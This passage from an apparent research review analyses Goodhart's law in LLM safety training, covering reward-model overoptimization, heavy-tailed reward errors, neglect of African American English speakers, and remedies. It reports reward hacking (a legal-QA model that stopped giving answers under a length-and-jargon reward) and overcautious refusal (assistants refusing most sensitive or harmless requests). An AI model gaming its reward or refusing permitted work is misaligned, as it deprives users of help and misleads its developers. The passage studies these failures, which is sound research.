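If the noise has half the variance of true safety, two thirds of the gain in measured safety is real. Stronger selection still makes the answers safer, so this effect wastes effort but does no damage. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as the easiest variant to correct, because one can estimate the noise and discount the scores accordingly.

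Extremal Goodhart occurs when selecting for a measure leads to cases unlike those in which the measure worked. Manheim and Garrabrant compare it to a wind gauge that reads too low above the speeds it was built for. A low toxicity score may be a good sign of politeness among ordinary comments, but the lowest scores may go to empty pleasantries or sentence fragments, and a model that learns to produce those isn't useful. This variant is harder to anticipate because the problem doesn't appear in ordinary outputs.

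Causal Goodhart occurs when a developer acts on something that accompanies safety but does not cause it. Careful writers tend to add warnings and leave out dangerous details, so answers with warnings are safer on average. Training a model to add warnings will improve any safety score that relies on them, but the model may still include the dangerous details.

Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone whose goals differ from those of the people using a measure exploits it. If a public safety ranking affects sales, a company can train its model on the ranking's test questions to raise its score. Manheim and Garrabrant discuss the "cobra effect", named after a story in which British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

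### Where more optimization starts to do damage

Gao and colleagues measured how far optimization could go before it made results worse. Because it would have been too expensive to have people judge every answer, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model and used most of the labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized GPT-3-style language models against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

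They used two kinds of optimization. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model itself. In both, the researchers measured how far the optimized model had moved from the original by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the distance that RLHF usually penalizes. With d as the square root of that divergence, the gold model's score followed

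d × (a − b × d) for best-of-n, and d × (a − b × ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy and the method. The score of the original model counts as zero.

The best-of-n curve rises to a peak and then falls. Its slope, a − 2bd, is zero at d = a/(2b), where the true reward is a²/(4b). The table uses a = 1 and b = 0.25, chosen for easy arithmetic. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

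| Answers per prompt (n) | KL divergence | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Ten answers per prompt give 83% of the greatest possible gain. Increasing the number of answers from 147 to 60,000 takes about 400 times as much work and loses a third of the gain, even though the proxy's score keeps improving.

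Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it also predicted later results for up to 60,000 well. Larger proxies and more training data made the decline gentler. A language model with 6 billion parameters did not over-optimize more than one with 1.2 billion, and both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

Random regressional noise cannot explain a decline, because with such noise, selecting harder would still help a little. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to the extremal variant. As optimization continues, the answers resemble those the proxy was trained on less and less. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length after extra length stops being useful.

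These experiments don't account for mistakes in the labels, because they treated the gold model's scores as correct. If annotators misjudge African American English (AAE) as rude, even a language model at the top of the curve will have fully inherited that error.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the over-optimization formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not stop over-optimization in these methods, so length was not the only flaw that training exploited.

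Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, added the amount of preference data to the picture. In a simplified mathematical model, they prove that the gain in true reward is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where σ is the spread of true reward among answers, K the KL divergence that the developer allows, M the number of comparisons in the data, and p the chance that an answer in the data is relevant to a given prompt. Optimizing harder raises this limit only until K reaches the logarithm of the relevant data. After that, the limit rises only with more data, and very slowly. Going from a thousand relevant comparisons to a million raises it by about 40%.

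They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of the logarithm explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest true reward reached, and the plain logarithm explained 99.0%. The experiments clearly show that extra data brings diminishing returns, but the two fits are so close that it is less clear which formula is right. The experiments concern the height of the peak and provide no new formula for the decline beyond it.

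The result suggests one way over-optimization could displace harm. Suppose 0.07% of 300,000 comparisons, or 210, involve AAE. The natural logarithms of 300,000 and 210 are 12.6 and 5.3. If a reward model learned nothing about AAE from comparisons in standard English, a KL budget suited to the whole dataset would be more than twice what the AAE data could support. Some of that knowledge surely carries over, so the real difference should be smaller. Still, a developer who uses one optimization strength for everyone may pass the peak first for the groups with the least data. Aouad and colleagues did not test this.

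### Rare errors with enormous scores

The distribution of a measure's errors matters as well as their average size. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat a reward as the true value of an answer plus an error. They prove that if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are not very rare, a model can earn an arbitrarily high average reward while staying almost identical to the original model and becoming no better.

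Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t². The original model then writes a text with an error above 1,000 once in a million times. A new model that writes such texts once in a thousand times gains at least 1 in average reward, with a KL divergence from the original of about 0.006. It can gain the same amount with a smaller KL divergence by writing texts with errors above a million. The original model writes these once in a trillion times, and the new one has to write them only once in a million times, for a KL divergence of about 0.00001. If the chance of an error above t is instead e^(−t), extreme texts become rare so quickly that the KL divergence required for the same gain approaches 1 instead of zero as the errors get larger.

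Optimizing an imperfect measure can lower true value. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when the measure's errors are independent and follow a power law with a thicker tail than true value has, a higher score goes with a lower true value among the highest-scoring cases.

Current reward models may not have this problem. Scores from the two open models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light tails. A search for texts that one of them overrated found a highest score of only 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. A reward with an upper limit, such as the probability from a toxicity classifier, avoids the problem. The danger is greater for unbounded scores, such as one that adds points for every warning or citation.

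### When an accurate measure leaves out a harm

An incomplete measure can cause problems even when it makes no errors. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents an economic model of workers who have several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. In this model, a bonus for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others.

For example, a developer might divide a fixed amount of training effort, such as computation, between teaching a language model to avoid insults (e₁) and to answer speakers of African American English well (e₂), so that e₁ + e₂ = 1. Suppose returns diminish, with the quality of each task equal to the square root of the effort spent on it. If the developer values both tasks equally, total quality is √e₁ + √e₂, which is highest when each task gets half the effort.

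Now let training give the tasks weights v₁ and v₂, so that it maximizes v₁√e₁ + v₂√e₂. At the maximum, shifting a little effort from one task to the other makes no difference:

v₁ / (2√e₁) = v₂ / (2√e₂), and therefore e₁ / e₂ = (v₁ / v₂)².

If the metric makes avoiding insults count twice as much as answering AAE speakers, it gets four times the effort.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, supply a formula for the weights. Let λ, between 0 and 1, be the degree to which the metric drives the model's behavior, as opposed to the developer's real goals. A measured task then has the weight λr + (1 − λ)w, where w is its true importance and r its weight in the metric. A task the metric omits has only (1 − λ)w. Setting r and w to 1 gives:

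| λ | Effort on avoiding insults | Effort on AAE speakers | Quality, insults | Quality, AAE | Total quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.707 | 0.707 | 1.414 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 20% | 0.894 | 0.447 | 1.342 |
| 0.9 | 99% | 1% | 0.995 | 0.100 | 1.095 |

All of the harm comes from what isn't measured. The metric already measures insults perfectly in every row, so a more accurate insult detector would change none of these numbers.

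Wang and Huang prove that whenever an evaluation influences a model but omits some aspects of quality that matter, those aspects get at most the ideal amount of effort, and usually less. The overall result is then worse than the best possible one. They conclude that this distortion is a structural feature of training, whichever method developers use.

The theorem is weaker than that conclusion suggests. It compares the trained model with an ideal one optimized for the developer's real goals, but harm is displaced only if a group is worse off than it was with the original model. A trained model can serve AAE speakers worse than the ideal would and still serve them better than the original did. The proof also assumes separate tasks that compete for a fixed amount of effort. Wang and Huang acknowledge that work on a measured task can improve an unmeasured one if both depend on the same skill.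 They report no experiments, so how closely real training matches their theoretical model remains open.

Holmstrom and Milgrom used their model to explain why employers may pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output. A bonus based on a good measure can lead workers to neglect unmeasured work, and that loss can exceed the gain in measured output. The equivalent for a language model is to optimize even an accurate harm metric gently when other important harms have no metric.

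### Closing a gap by making someone worse off

A measure of fairness can be incomplete too. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly in standard English and 80% in African American English (AAE), and its developer's metric is the ten-point gap. The developer can reduce the gap to zero by raising accuracy in AAE to 90% or by lowering accuracy in standard English to 80%. Lowering accuracy is usually much easier, but it helps no one.

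The second outcome, which philosophers call leveling down, is a clear case of displaced harm. Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell have criticized fairness methods in machine learning for producing it.

Welbl and colleagues' toxicity filters raised loss most on text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted better than text about European Americans. A metric based on the gap between the two groups would have improved as a result, at least until loss on text about Hispanic Americans became the higher of the two.

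Making one group worse off can sometimes be fair when groups compete for something scarce. If a hiring program favors men for ten jobs, treating women equally will give men fewer of the jobs and women more. But making a model's answers in standard English worse doesn't help speakers of African American English (AAE). Developers can rule out this kind of leveling down, in which one group loses and no group gains, by tracking each group's results separately and requiring that none fall.

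### Harmlessness training that ends in evasion

A model can easily score well on harmlessness by saying nothing useful. Bai, Jones and colleagues encountered this problem while training Anthropic's early assistants. At one stage, many of their models gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question. They would tell a user who expressed the slightest displeasure to seek therapy or other professional help.

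The researchers blame optimizing too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. When they scored a 52-billion-parameter model during training, its harmlessness scores reached the upper end of the range in the human comparison data, where the reward model had few examples to learn from. Its helpfulness scores stayed well within the range.

The data collection method probably made this worse. Crowdworkers tried to provoke the model and, at each turn, chose the more harmful of two replies. The reward model therefore learned a lot about bad answers and little about very good ones, such as explaining why a request is dangerous and trying to talk the person out of it. Replying "I can't answer that" was enough to get a high score and was much easier to learn. Wang and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of training on a single score, which gives the same value to very different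 behaviors and so lets the model learn whichever is easiest.

Using a larger share of prompts about helpfulness partly solved the problem, which supports the diagnosis. But the researchers observed this during development. They did not vary only the strength of harmlessness training and measure evasiveness at each level, which would have shown where the damage began. The harmlessness score also had both kinds of flaw, since it omitted usefulness and was probably unreliable at the top of its range.

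A newer experiment, which did not use a harm metric, shows how completely a model can stop answering questions. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded it for citations, legal jargon and length. They asked it to end each response with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", but the reward did not depend on whether it did so or whether the answer was right.

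After training, the share of responses with a proper answer on 320 test questions fell from 90% to 10.9%, and accuracy fell from 50% to 7.2%. The missing answers account for the whole fall in accuracy, since the model was right on 65.7% of the roughly 35 questions it still answered, compared with 55.6% of answered questions before training. However, 35 questions are too few to show that the model kept its legal reasoning ability.

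Sahoo and Shenk cannot yet say whether the model learned to avoid committing to an answer or just reached the token limit before giving one. Responses could have at most 256 tokens and averaged about 250 by the second half of training, so the limit may have cut off the answer, which had to come last. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would settle the question. Either way, the reward caused the failure because it rewarded length and gave no credit for an answer. The study used only one model and one training run.

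They also prove that under such a reward, a model that never answers loses no reward as long as its style stays the same. A harm metric gives a stronger incentive not to answer, because only an answer can turn out to be harmful.

### Remedies and what they leave unfixed

**Early stopping** ends the optimization before the damage outweighs the gain, but it is hard to know when to stop. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. Gao and colleagues could forecast their curve only because they could measure the true reward with the gold model. With real users, developers have to watch for the turning point during optimization.

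Bai, Jones and colleagues show one way to do that. They split their human comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized a language model against only one of them. The two reward models agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used in training gave higher scores. A developer could stop training when the scores diverge. But both reward models learned from the same kind of labels, so they may share mistakes and miss the same harms. Stopping early also limits but can't prevent a harm that grows from the first step, such as the neglect of AAE speakers in the two-task example.

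**KL penalties** keep the trained model close to the original. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalties worked like early stopping. The true reward at a given distance from the original model was the same with or without a penalty, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. Penalties offer little protection against heavy-tailed errors, and a weak penalty applied throughout Sahoo and Shenk's experiment did not prevent the collapse.

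A KL penalty can also fail to protect small groups, because it averages over prompts. If 0.07% of prompts are in African American English, a drastic change on those prompts, with a KL divergence of 10, adds only 0.007 to the average. Developers could measure the divergence separately for each dialect, if they can identify the dialects.

**Reward-model ensembles** combine the scores of several reward models so that a model can't score well by exploiting errors peculiar to one of them. The benefit depends on how many errors the reward models share. Suppose true safety has a variance of 1 and each reward model's errors also have a variance of 1, half of it common to all. By the formula for regressional Goodhart, half of any measured gain with a single reward model is real. Averaging four reward models raises that to about 62%, and adding more can't raise it above 67%. Aouad and colleagues cite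 research in which ensembles reduced over-optimization, including a paper with the phrase "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking" in its title. Reward models trained on the same mislabeled AAE tweets will make the same mistake, and adding more of them won't reveal a harm that none of them measures.

**Thresholds** change the goal from "as harmless as possible" to "harmless enough". In the two-task example with λ = 0.5, suppose the metric stops rewarding improvement once the quality of avoiding insults reaches 0.75. Then 56% of the training effort goes to insults and 44% to AAE speakers, and total quality rises from 1.342 to 1.411, almost the maximum of 1.414. But the threshold has to be moderate, because one above 0.894 would be higher than the quality training reaches without a threshold, and so would change nothing.

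A threshold also does not correct the measure, so a classifier that underrates harmless AAE will still reject too much of it. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the measure's errors are heavy-tailed, accepting only answers above an ever higher threshold eventually brings no improvement, because nearly all the answers that pass were scored too high by mistake.

**Fresh labels** help when the model gives answers unlike those its reward model was trained on. Bai, Jones and colleagues repeatedly had crowdworkers compare answers from their latest models, then retrained the reward model on the results. In a controlled test with datasets of equal size, crowdworkers preferred the model trained partly on newer comparisons. If Gao and colleagues' formula holds in every round, dividing a distance d into k rounds raises the final true reward by b × d × ln k. New labels still miss a harm if nobody asks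 the annotators about it.

The direct remedy for an omission is to **add the missing measure**. In the two-task example, measuring how well the model answers AAE speakers and giving this the same weight as insults restores the even split. But if the new measure gets only a tenth of the weight, effort on AAE speakers rises from 20% to just 23%.

A new measure must also fail in different ways from the old one. Sahoo and Shenk designed a score to detect responses that merely look lawyerly, but it depended mostly on length, which the reward was already pushing up. The score rose to 0.98 out of 1 for nearly every response, so it no longer distinguished good responses from bad ones. It would be useful to pair a harmlessness score with a test of whether people got the information they asked for, since evasive answers fail that test.

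No list of measures will be complete. Wang and Huang make this point about models that use tools, since each pair of tools can fail in its own way. Ten tools form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so checking every pair soon exceeds most budgets. Combinations of user groups and forms of harm multiply in the same way. A developer with a limited budget should probably start with the groups that have the least training data and the harms that refusing or saying less would make worse, because problems in these areas don't show up in a harmlessness score.

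## How to tell the causes apart and choose a remedy

Different causes can leave the same damage in a finished model, so symptoms alone are a poor guide to the cause. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats the variants of Goodhart's law only as candidate explanations until there is evidence of the mechanism. Developers can tell causes apart by training several versions of a model that differ in one respect and measuring how badly each serves the affected group, because different causes respond differently to changes in training.

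The table gives the result to expect when a single cause is at work and everything else stays the same.

| Cause | Classifier with different errors | Harmless examples that resemble the harmful ones | Larger model | Stronger optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited error | Harm moves to the texts the new classifier misjudges | Little change while the labels are wrong | Little change, or closer copying of the errors | Harm is present at low strength and grows |
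| Shortcut | Little change if the labels were already right | Harm falls sharply | Unclear | Harm grows and spreads to less similar requests |
| Limited capacity | Little change | Little change | Harm falls, especially on rare kinds of text | Harm grows |
| Over-optimization | The score and human judgment diverge at a different point | Little change | Little change | The score keeps improving while human judgment gets worse |

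Developers can test for inherited error more specifically than for the other causes, because they can check it text by text. Suppose classifiers A and B misjudge different harmless tweets. Developers can detoxify one copy of a language model with A and another with B, then compare the copies on the tweets that only A misjudges and on those that only B misjudges. If the copies inherit errors, each will do worse on the tweets that its own classifier misjudges. General damage from detoxification would affect both sets of tweets in both copies, so it could not produce that pattern.

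Nobody seems to have published this comparison for toxicity. *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models* (2022) comes fairly close, since it detoxifies a language model with a reward model trained to be less biased about identity groups. It reports better results than existing methods, but those methods also differ from it in ways other than the classifier. *Representation Surgery* (2024) varied the dialect bias in the data for a classifier that labels tweets positive or negative. As the bias increased, so did the difference between African American English and standard English in how often the classifier recognized positive tweets. This is the dose-response pattern to look for, but the paper shows it only for the classifier, not for a language model trained with it.

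Before blaming a classifier for dialect bias, developers should check that it doesn't react the same way to any unusual text. *Not Safe for All* (2026) did this for the safety filters of image generators by comparing prompts in several dialects with prompts containing random typos that changed the text about as much. Some dialects affected the filters considerably, while the typos hardly affected them. Indian English had almost no effect beyond that of typos, so the filters were not reacting to every nonstandard variety. Mire and colleagues' results for reward models need the same control.

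If the cause is a shortcut, the labels should pass an audit by people who know the dialect or group concerned, but the model should still fail on harmless requests that share some feature with the harmful training requests.

The effect of size on shortcuts is hard to predict. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) cites evidence that models with more parameters than they need can be more prone to shortcuts, because they can memorize the exceptions instead of learning the right feature. An improvement with size doesn't prove that capacity was the problem, since larger models may also be less affected by conflicts between goals. Training a model of the original size on both goals together helps test this, because if it meets both, it had enough capacity.

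### Why optimization strength settles little

Harm grows with strength in every row of the table, so that growth alone does not identify the cause. In the steering formula, the gap between a fairly judged text and an equally harmless but underrated one is the ratio of their scores raised to the power w, where w is the strength. A dialect gap that widens under stronger detoxification is therefore expected from inherited error, and it is not evidence that developers have optimized a good metric too far.

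To detect over-optimization, developers need human ratings of the whole answer at several strengths. If people rate only toxicity, the ratings may improve steadily while the answers become useless. Over-optimization should make the ratings improve at first and then get worse while the score continues to rise, whereas inherited error should make the logarithm of the gap rise from zero in a roughly straight line.

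Real curves are less regular. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with either clean labels or 25% random label noise. They used these models to choose the best of up to 12,600 answers, with a separate reward model serving in place of human judgment. Noise made the eventual decline in quality more pronounced, but in some runs quality fell as soon as selection began, and in others it fell or stayed flat before rising. Damage at low strength is therefore a sign of inherited error only if it occurs on the texts that the classifier misjudges.

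Very strong optimization can also hide the evidence for a shortcut. This happened in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* when Llama 3 was trained only on refusals and refused nearly everything.

Changing a filter's threshold sometimes barely changes what it removes. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open collection of three trillion tokens for training language models, found that its toxicity classifier gave most comments scores close to 0 or 1. Thresholds anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9 would therefore remove much the same text. A developer who tried several of them and saw no difference would still not know what stronger filtering does.

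### Keeping everything else the same

Changing one thing in training often changes another. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), which describes a Brazilian Portuguese model, increased the number of harmful prompts behind the model's safety data from 50 to 465 and kept the amount of general data constant. Over-refusal nearly doubled, but either the added prompts or the smaller share of general data, which fell from about 49% to 10.6%, could have been the cause. The paper then varied only that share, from 10% to 60%, and recommends 40%. At that share, the model scored 93.8% on safety and refused 8.8% of harmless requests, though the test was too small to distinguish 40% from 30% or 50%.

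*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reports a similar problem in its control experiment, which compared training on answers with training on refusals. The answers included 1,000 different texts, but one set of refusals had only 154 and another had one, so any difference in the results could come from repetition rather than refusal. The models trained on refusals also refused indiscriminately. Such models pass every safety test, so the experiment could not show whether they had stayed safe or had lost the ability to respond selectively.

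Filtering a language model's training data can unintentionally change a classifier that relies on the model. PPLM's toxicity classifier, for example, takes the model's hidden states as input. After the strictest filter used by Welbl and colleagues, the classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of toxic texts it catches with the share of its flags that are correct, fell from 0.78 to 0.73.

Comparing commercial models makes it even harder to isolate the cause. Yuan and colleagues compared o3 with GPT-5, in addition to a matched pair of models. The commercial comparison is more realistic, but o3 and GPT-5 also differ in architecture, training data and general ability, so it can't show how much of the difference in results comes from safety training.

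### When two causes interact

Testing one change at a time can miss causes that depend on each other. A factorial experiment avoids this by training a version of the model for every combination of changes.

Suppose a model refuses 40% of harmless requests that mention gay people. A classifier decides which training requests the model should learn to refuse or answer. The developer can correct the classifier, add harmless training requests that resemble harmful ones, or both. The refusal rates in this table are invented.

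| | General harmless examples | Matched harmless examples |
|---|---|---|
| Biased classifier | 40% | 36% |
| Corrected classifier | 34% | 6% |

On their own, the matched examples reduce refusals by 4 points and the corrected classifier by 6. If the two effects simply added up, doing both would leave a refusal rate of 30%. It actually leaves 6%. The interaction is the difference between what matching achieves with each classifier:

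(34 − 6) − (40 − 36) = 24 points.

Adding the matched examples alone doesn't help much, because the biased classifier marks many of them as harmful and training then teaches the model to refuse them. Correcting the classifier alone doesn't help much either, because the training data still contain few harmless requests that mention gay people. A developer who tried each remedy separately would probably give up on both.

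With 1,000 test requests for each version, the standard error of the interaction is about 2.7 points, so the 24-point interaction is clearly more than chance. The 4-point effect has a standard error of about 2.2 points and could be due to chance. Results also vary between training runs, so each version needs several runs. Testing at two model sizes and two optimization strengths would make 16 versions, or 48 runs at three runs each, which is feasible for small models but hardly for the largest ones.

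Alavi's linear model has a real interaction of this kind between shortcuts and bad edits, which act like wrong labels. In the earlier example with one uncorrected shortcut, the model could tolerate bad edits up to a third of the total. A second uncorrected shortcut of the same strength lowers that limit to 18%. Removing a shortcut can therefore make a model less sensitive to labeling errors.

### Experiments that varied more than one factor

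No published experiment seems to have combined biased and corrected toxicity classifiers with different model sizes and measured the harm to a group, although some experiments vary other pairs of factors.

In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) tested matched harmless examples on two Meta models, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. Jailbreaks are requests worded to get around a model's safety training, for example through role-play. For each model, the researchers picked the jailbreaks that most often produced harmful answers and trained one version to respond to them safely. They trained a second version on the same jailbreaks in the same order, but also taught it to answer an equal number of harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks.

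| Model and training | Harmless jailbreak-style requests refused | Plain harmless requests refused | Jailbreaks answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before | 22.4% | 4.5% | 11.5% |
| 8B, jailbreaks only | 83.8% | 32.0% | 2.1% |
| 8B, with harmless examples | 49.0% | 14.3% | 5.1% |
| 3B, before | 14.3% | 5.1% | 20.1% |
| 3B, jailbreaks only | 90.0% | 55.1% | 1.1% |
| 3B, with harmless examples | 66.2% | 19.0% | 3.4% |

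The harmless examples reduced refusals in both models, as expected if the models had learned to refuse anything written like a jailbreak. The results don't show a consistent effect of model size. On jailbreak-style requests, refusals fell by 35 points in the larger model and 24 in the smaller one, which might mean that the smaller model had more trouble telling the two kinds apart. But on plain requests, refusals fell by 18 points in the larger model and 36 in the smaller one.

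Besides size, the two models also differed in their release and in the jailbreaks they were trained on. Gupta and colleagues did not train a version on jailbreaks mixed with ordinary harmless requests, so we can't tell whether the style of the harmless examples mattered or whether any harmless examples would have worked.

Aouad and colleagues combined more factors, varying the size of the reward model, the amount of data, label noise and optimization strength. But they tested their largest reward model only with clean labels, and they measured average reward rather than harm to any group. They also tested random noise rather than consistent bias, changing 33.6% of the labels, mostly where two answers were almost equally good. Random errors tend to average out as the data grow, but annotators who consistently misjudge AAE will make the same mistake in a larger dataset.

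In Gaebler and colleagues' experiment, the effect of biased labels depended on a second factor, the kind of reward model. A factorial experiment can also show that a result holds under different conditions. *Refuse without Refusal* trained models on safety responses that contained a refusal, an explanation or both, with between 256 and 2,048 examples. Explanations alone led to the fewest false refusals at every dataset size.

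### When the training data cannot identify the shortcut

Sometimes no analysis of the training data can show which feature is the shortcut. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, give an example with two features, which they apply to pictures of handwritten digits printed in red or green. Each picture has one of two labels. The digit's shape matches the label in 75% of the pictures and its color matches in 85%. Two different histories could have produced these data:

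- Shape is the real feature and matches 75% of the time everywhere. Color is a coincidence that matches 80% of the time in one source of pictures and 90% in another.
- Color is the real feature and matches 85% of the time everywhere. Shape is a coincidence that matches 80% of the time in one source and 70% in the other.

If each source supplies half of the pictures, both histories give the same mixture. Shape and color both match in 63.75% of pictures, only shape in 11.25%, only color in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%. A method given only the mixture cannot tell which history produced it. Lin and colleagues prove that this problem arises generally when data from several sources are mixed without a record of each example's source.

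The paper also tested a method that estimates the sources. On new pictures in which the coincidence was mostly reversed, this method was right 67.2% of the time when shape was the real feature, but only 17.8% of the time when color was. A method that was given the sources was right 66.4% and 84.7% of the time, respectively.

Developers should record which website, period and annotators each example came from, so that they can compare sources. If the word "gay" is strongly linked to toxicity on one forum but only weakly on another, the link is more likely to be a coincidence of the data. Developers can also edit one feature of an example at a time and ask people whether the label should change. In safety training, people can often answer this because they already know, for example, that naming a minority is not an insult. It is harder to think of all the features worth checking.

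### When loss hides the harm

A small change in loss can hide a strong bias, because loss per token spreads the effect of rejecting a text over its whole length. This is the reason for the limit on output filtering that Welbl and colleagues proved, −(ln ε)/n per token. Suppose the filter accepts each text x with probability c(x), which is never below ε. If p(x) is the original model's probability of writing the text, the filtered model's probability is

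q(x) = p(x) × c(x) / Z,

where Z is the average acceptance rate. Since Z is at most 1 and c(x) at least ε, q(x) is at least ε × p(x). Taking logarithms and dividing by the number of tokens, n, gives the limit.

With ε = 0.25 and n = 100, the loss rises by at most 0.014, which is a 1.4% rise in perplexity. A filter could stay within this limit while rejecting three quarters of texts about female actors and accepting everything else, which would make those texts four times rarer relative to others.

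Counting how many texts about each group the filter rejects is more informative than measuring the rise in loss. In one calculation, Welbl and colleagues set ε to one in a hundred million and used a strict threshold of 0.05. They put the rise in loss at no more than 0.05 for sentences about African Americans and 0.02 for those about male actors. Both increases look negligible, but if the sentences averaged 30 tokens, each rejection would add 18.4/30, or about 0.61, to that sentence's loss. The filter would then be rejecting about 8% of the sentences about African Americans and 3% of those about male actors.

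The proof applies only to filtering finished outputs. Filtering training data can raise loss much more, but Welbl and colleagues advise the same caution there because such filtering also removes whole documents.

### Remedies that miss the cause

A larger model can make errors inherited from its labels worse. Suppose annotators call 60% of harmless AAE sentences toxic, but only 10% of other harmless sentences, and AAE makes up 5% of the harmless sentences. A model too small to tell the dialects apart would give every harmless sentence the same probability of being toxic, 0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 10% = 12.5%. A larger model that recognizes AAE would predict 60% for AAE sentences and 10% for the rest. The larger model has a lower loss on these labels, but it is much worse for AAE speakers.

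Relabeling the training data with a fairer classifier won't reduce refusal triggers if the labels were already right. The labels would stay the same, so training on them would produce the same model. A fairer classifier can help only if developers also use it to find more harmless examples or to grade the model's answers.

Collecting a more representative sample may not remove a shortcut. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* separates correlations caused by careless sampling from those that exist in the world, and better sampling corrects only the first kind. People direct a lot of abuse at minorities, so even a perfectly representative sample of online comments may link "gay" with toxicity. To counter that link, developers have to add more harmless comments containing the word than they would find naturally.

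Early stopping reduces inherited error but can't eliminate it. In the earlier steering example, the classifier gave two equally harmless sentences scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and a toxic sentence 0.3. To keep the misjudged sentence from becoming more than 10% rarer than the other harmless one, the strength w would have to stay below ln 1.1 / ln 1.5, or about 0.24. At that strength, the toxic sentence becomes only 1.3 times rarer, which is almost no detoxification.

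Developers can't run a full factorial experiment for every reported problem, so it makes sense to begin with the checks that take the least work. People who know the affected group can review a few hundred labels and classifier scores in a few days. If they find many errors on the texts that the model handles badly, developers should correct those first, because biased labels can also spoil matched examples and distort what a larger model learns. If the labels are sound, developers can look for a shortcut by rewording harmless requests one feature at a time, which requires no training. They can then have people rate versions of the model saved during training to see whether optimization went too far. Training a larger model takes the most resources, so it should usually come last.
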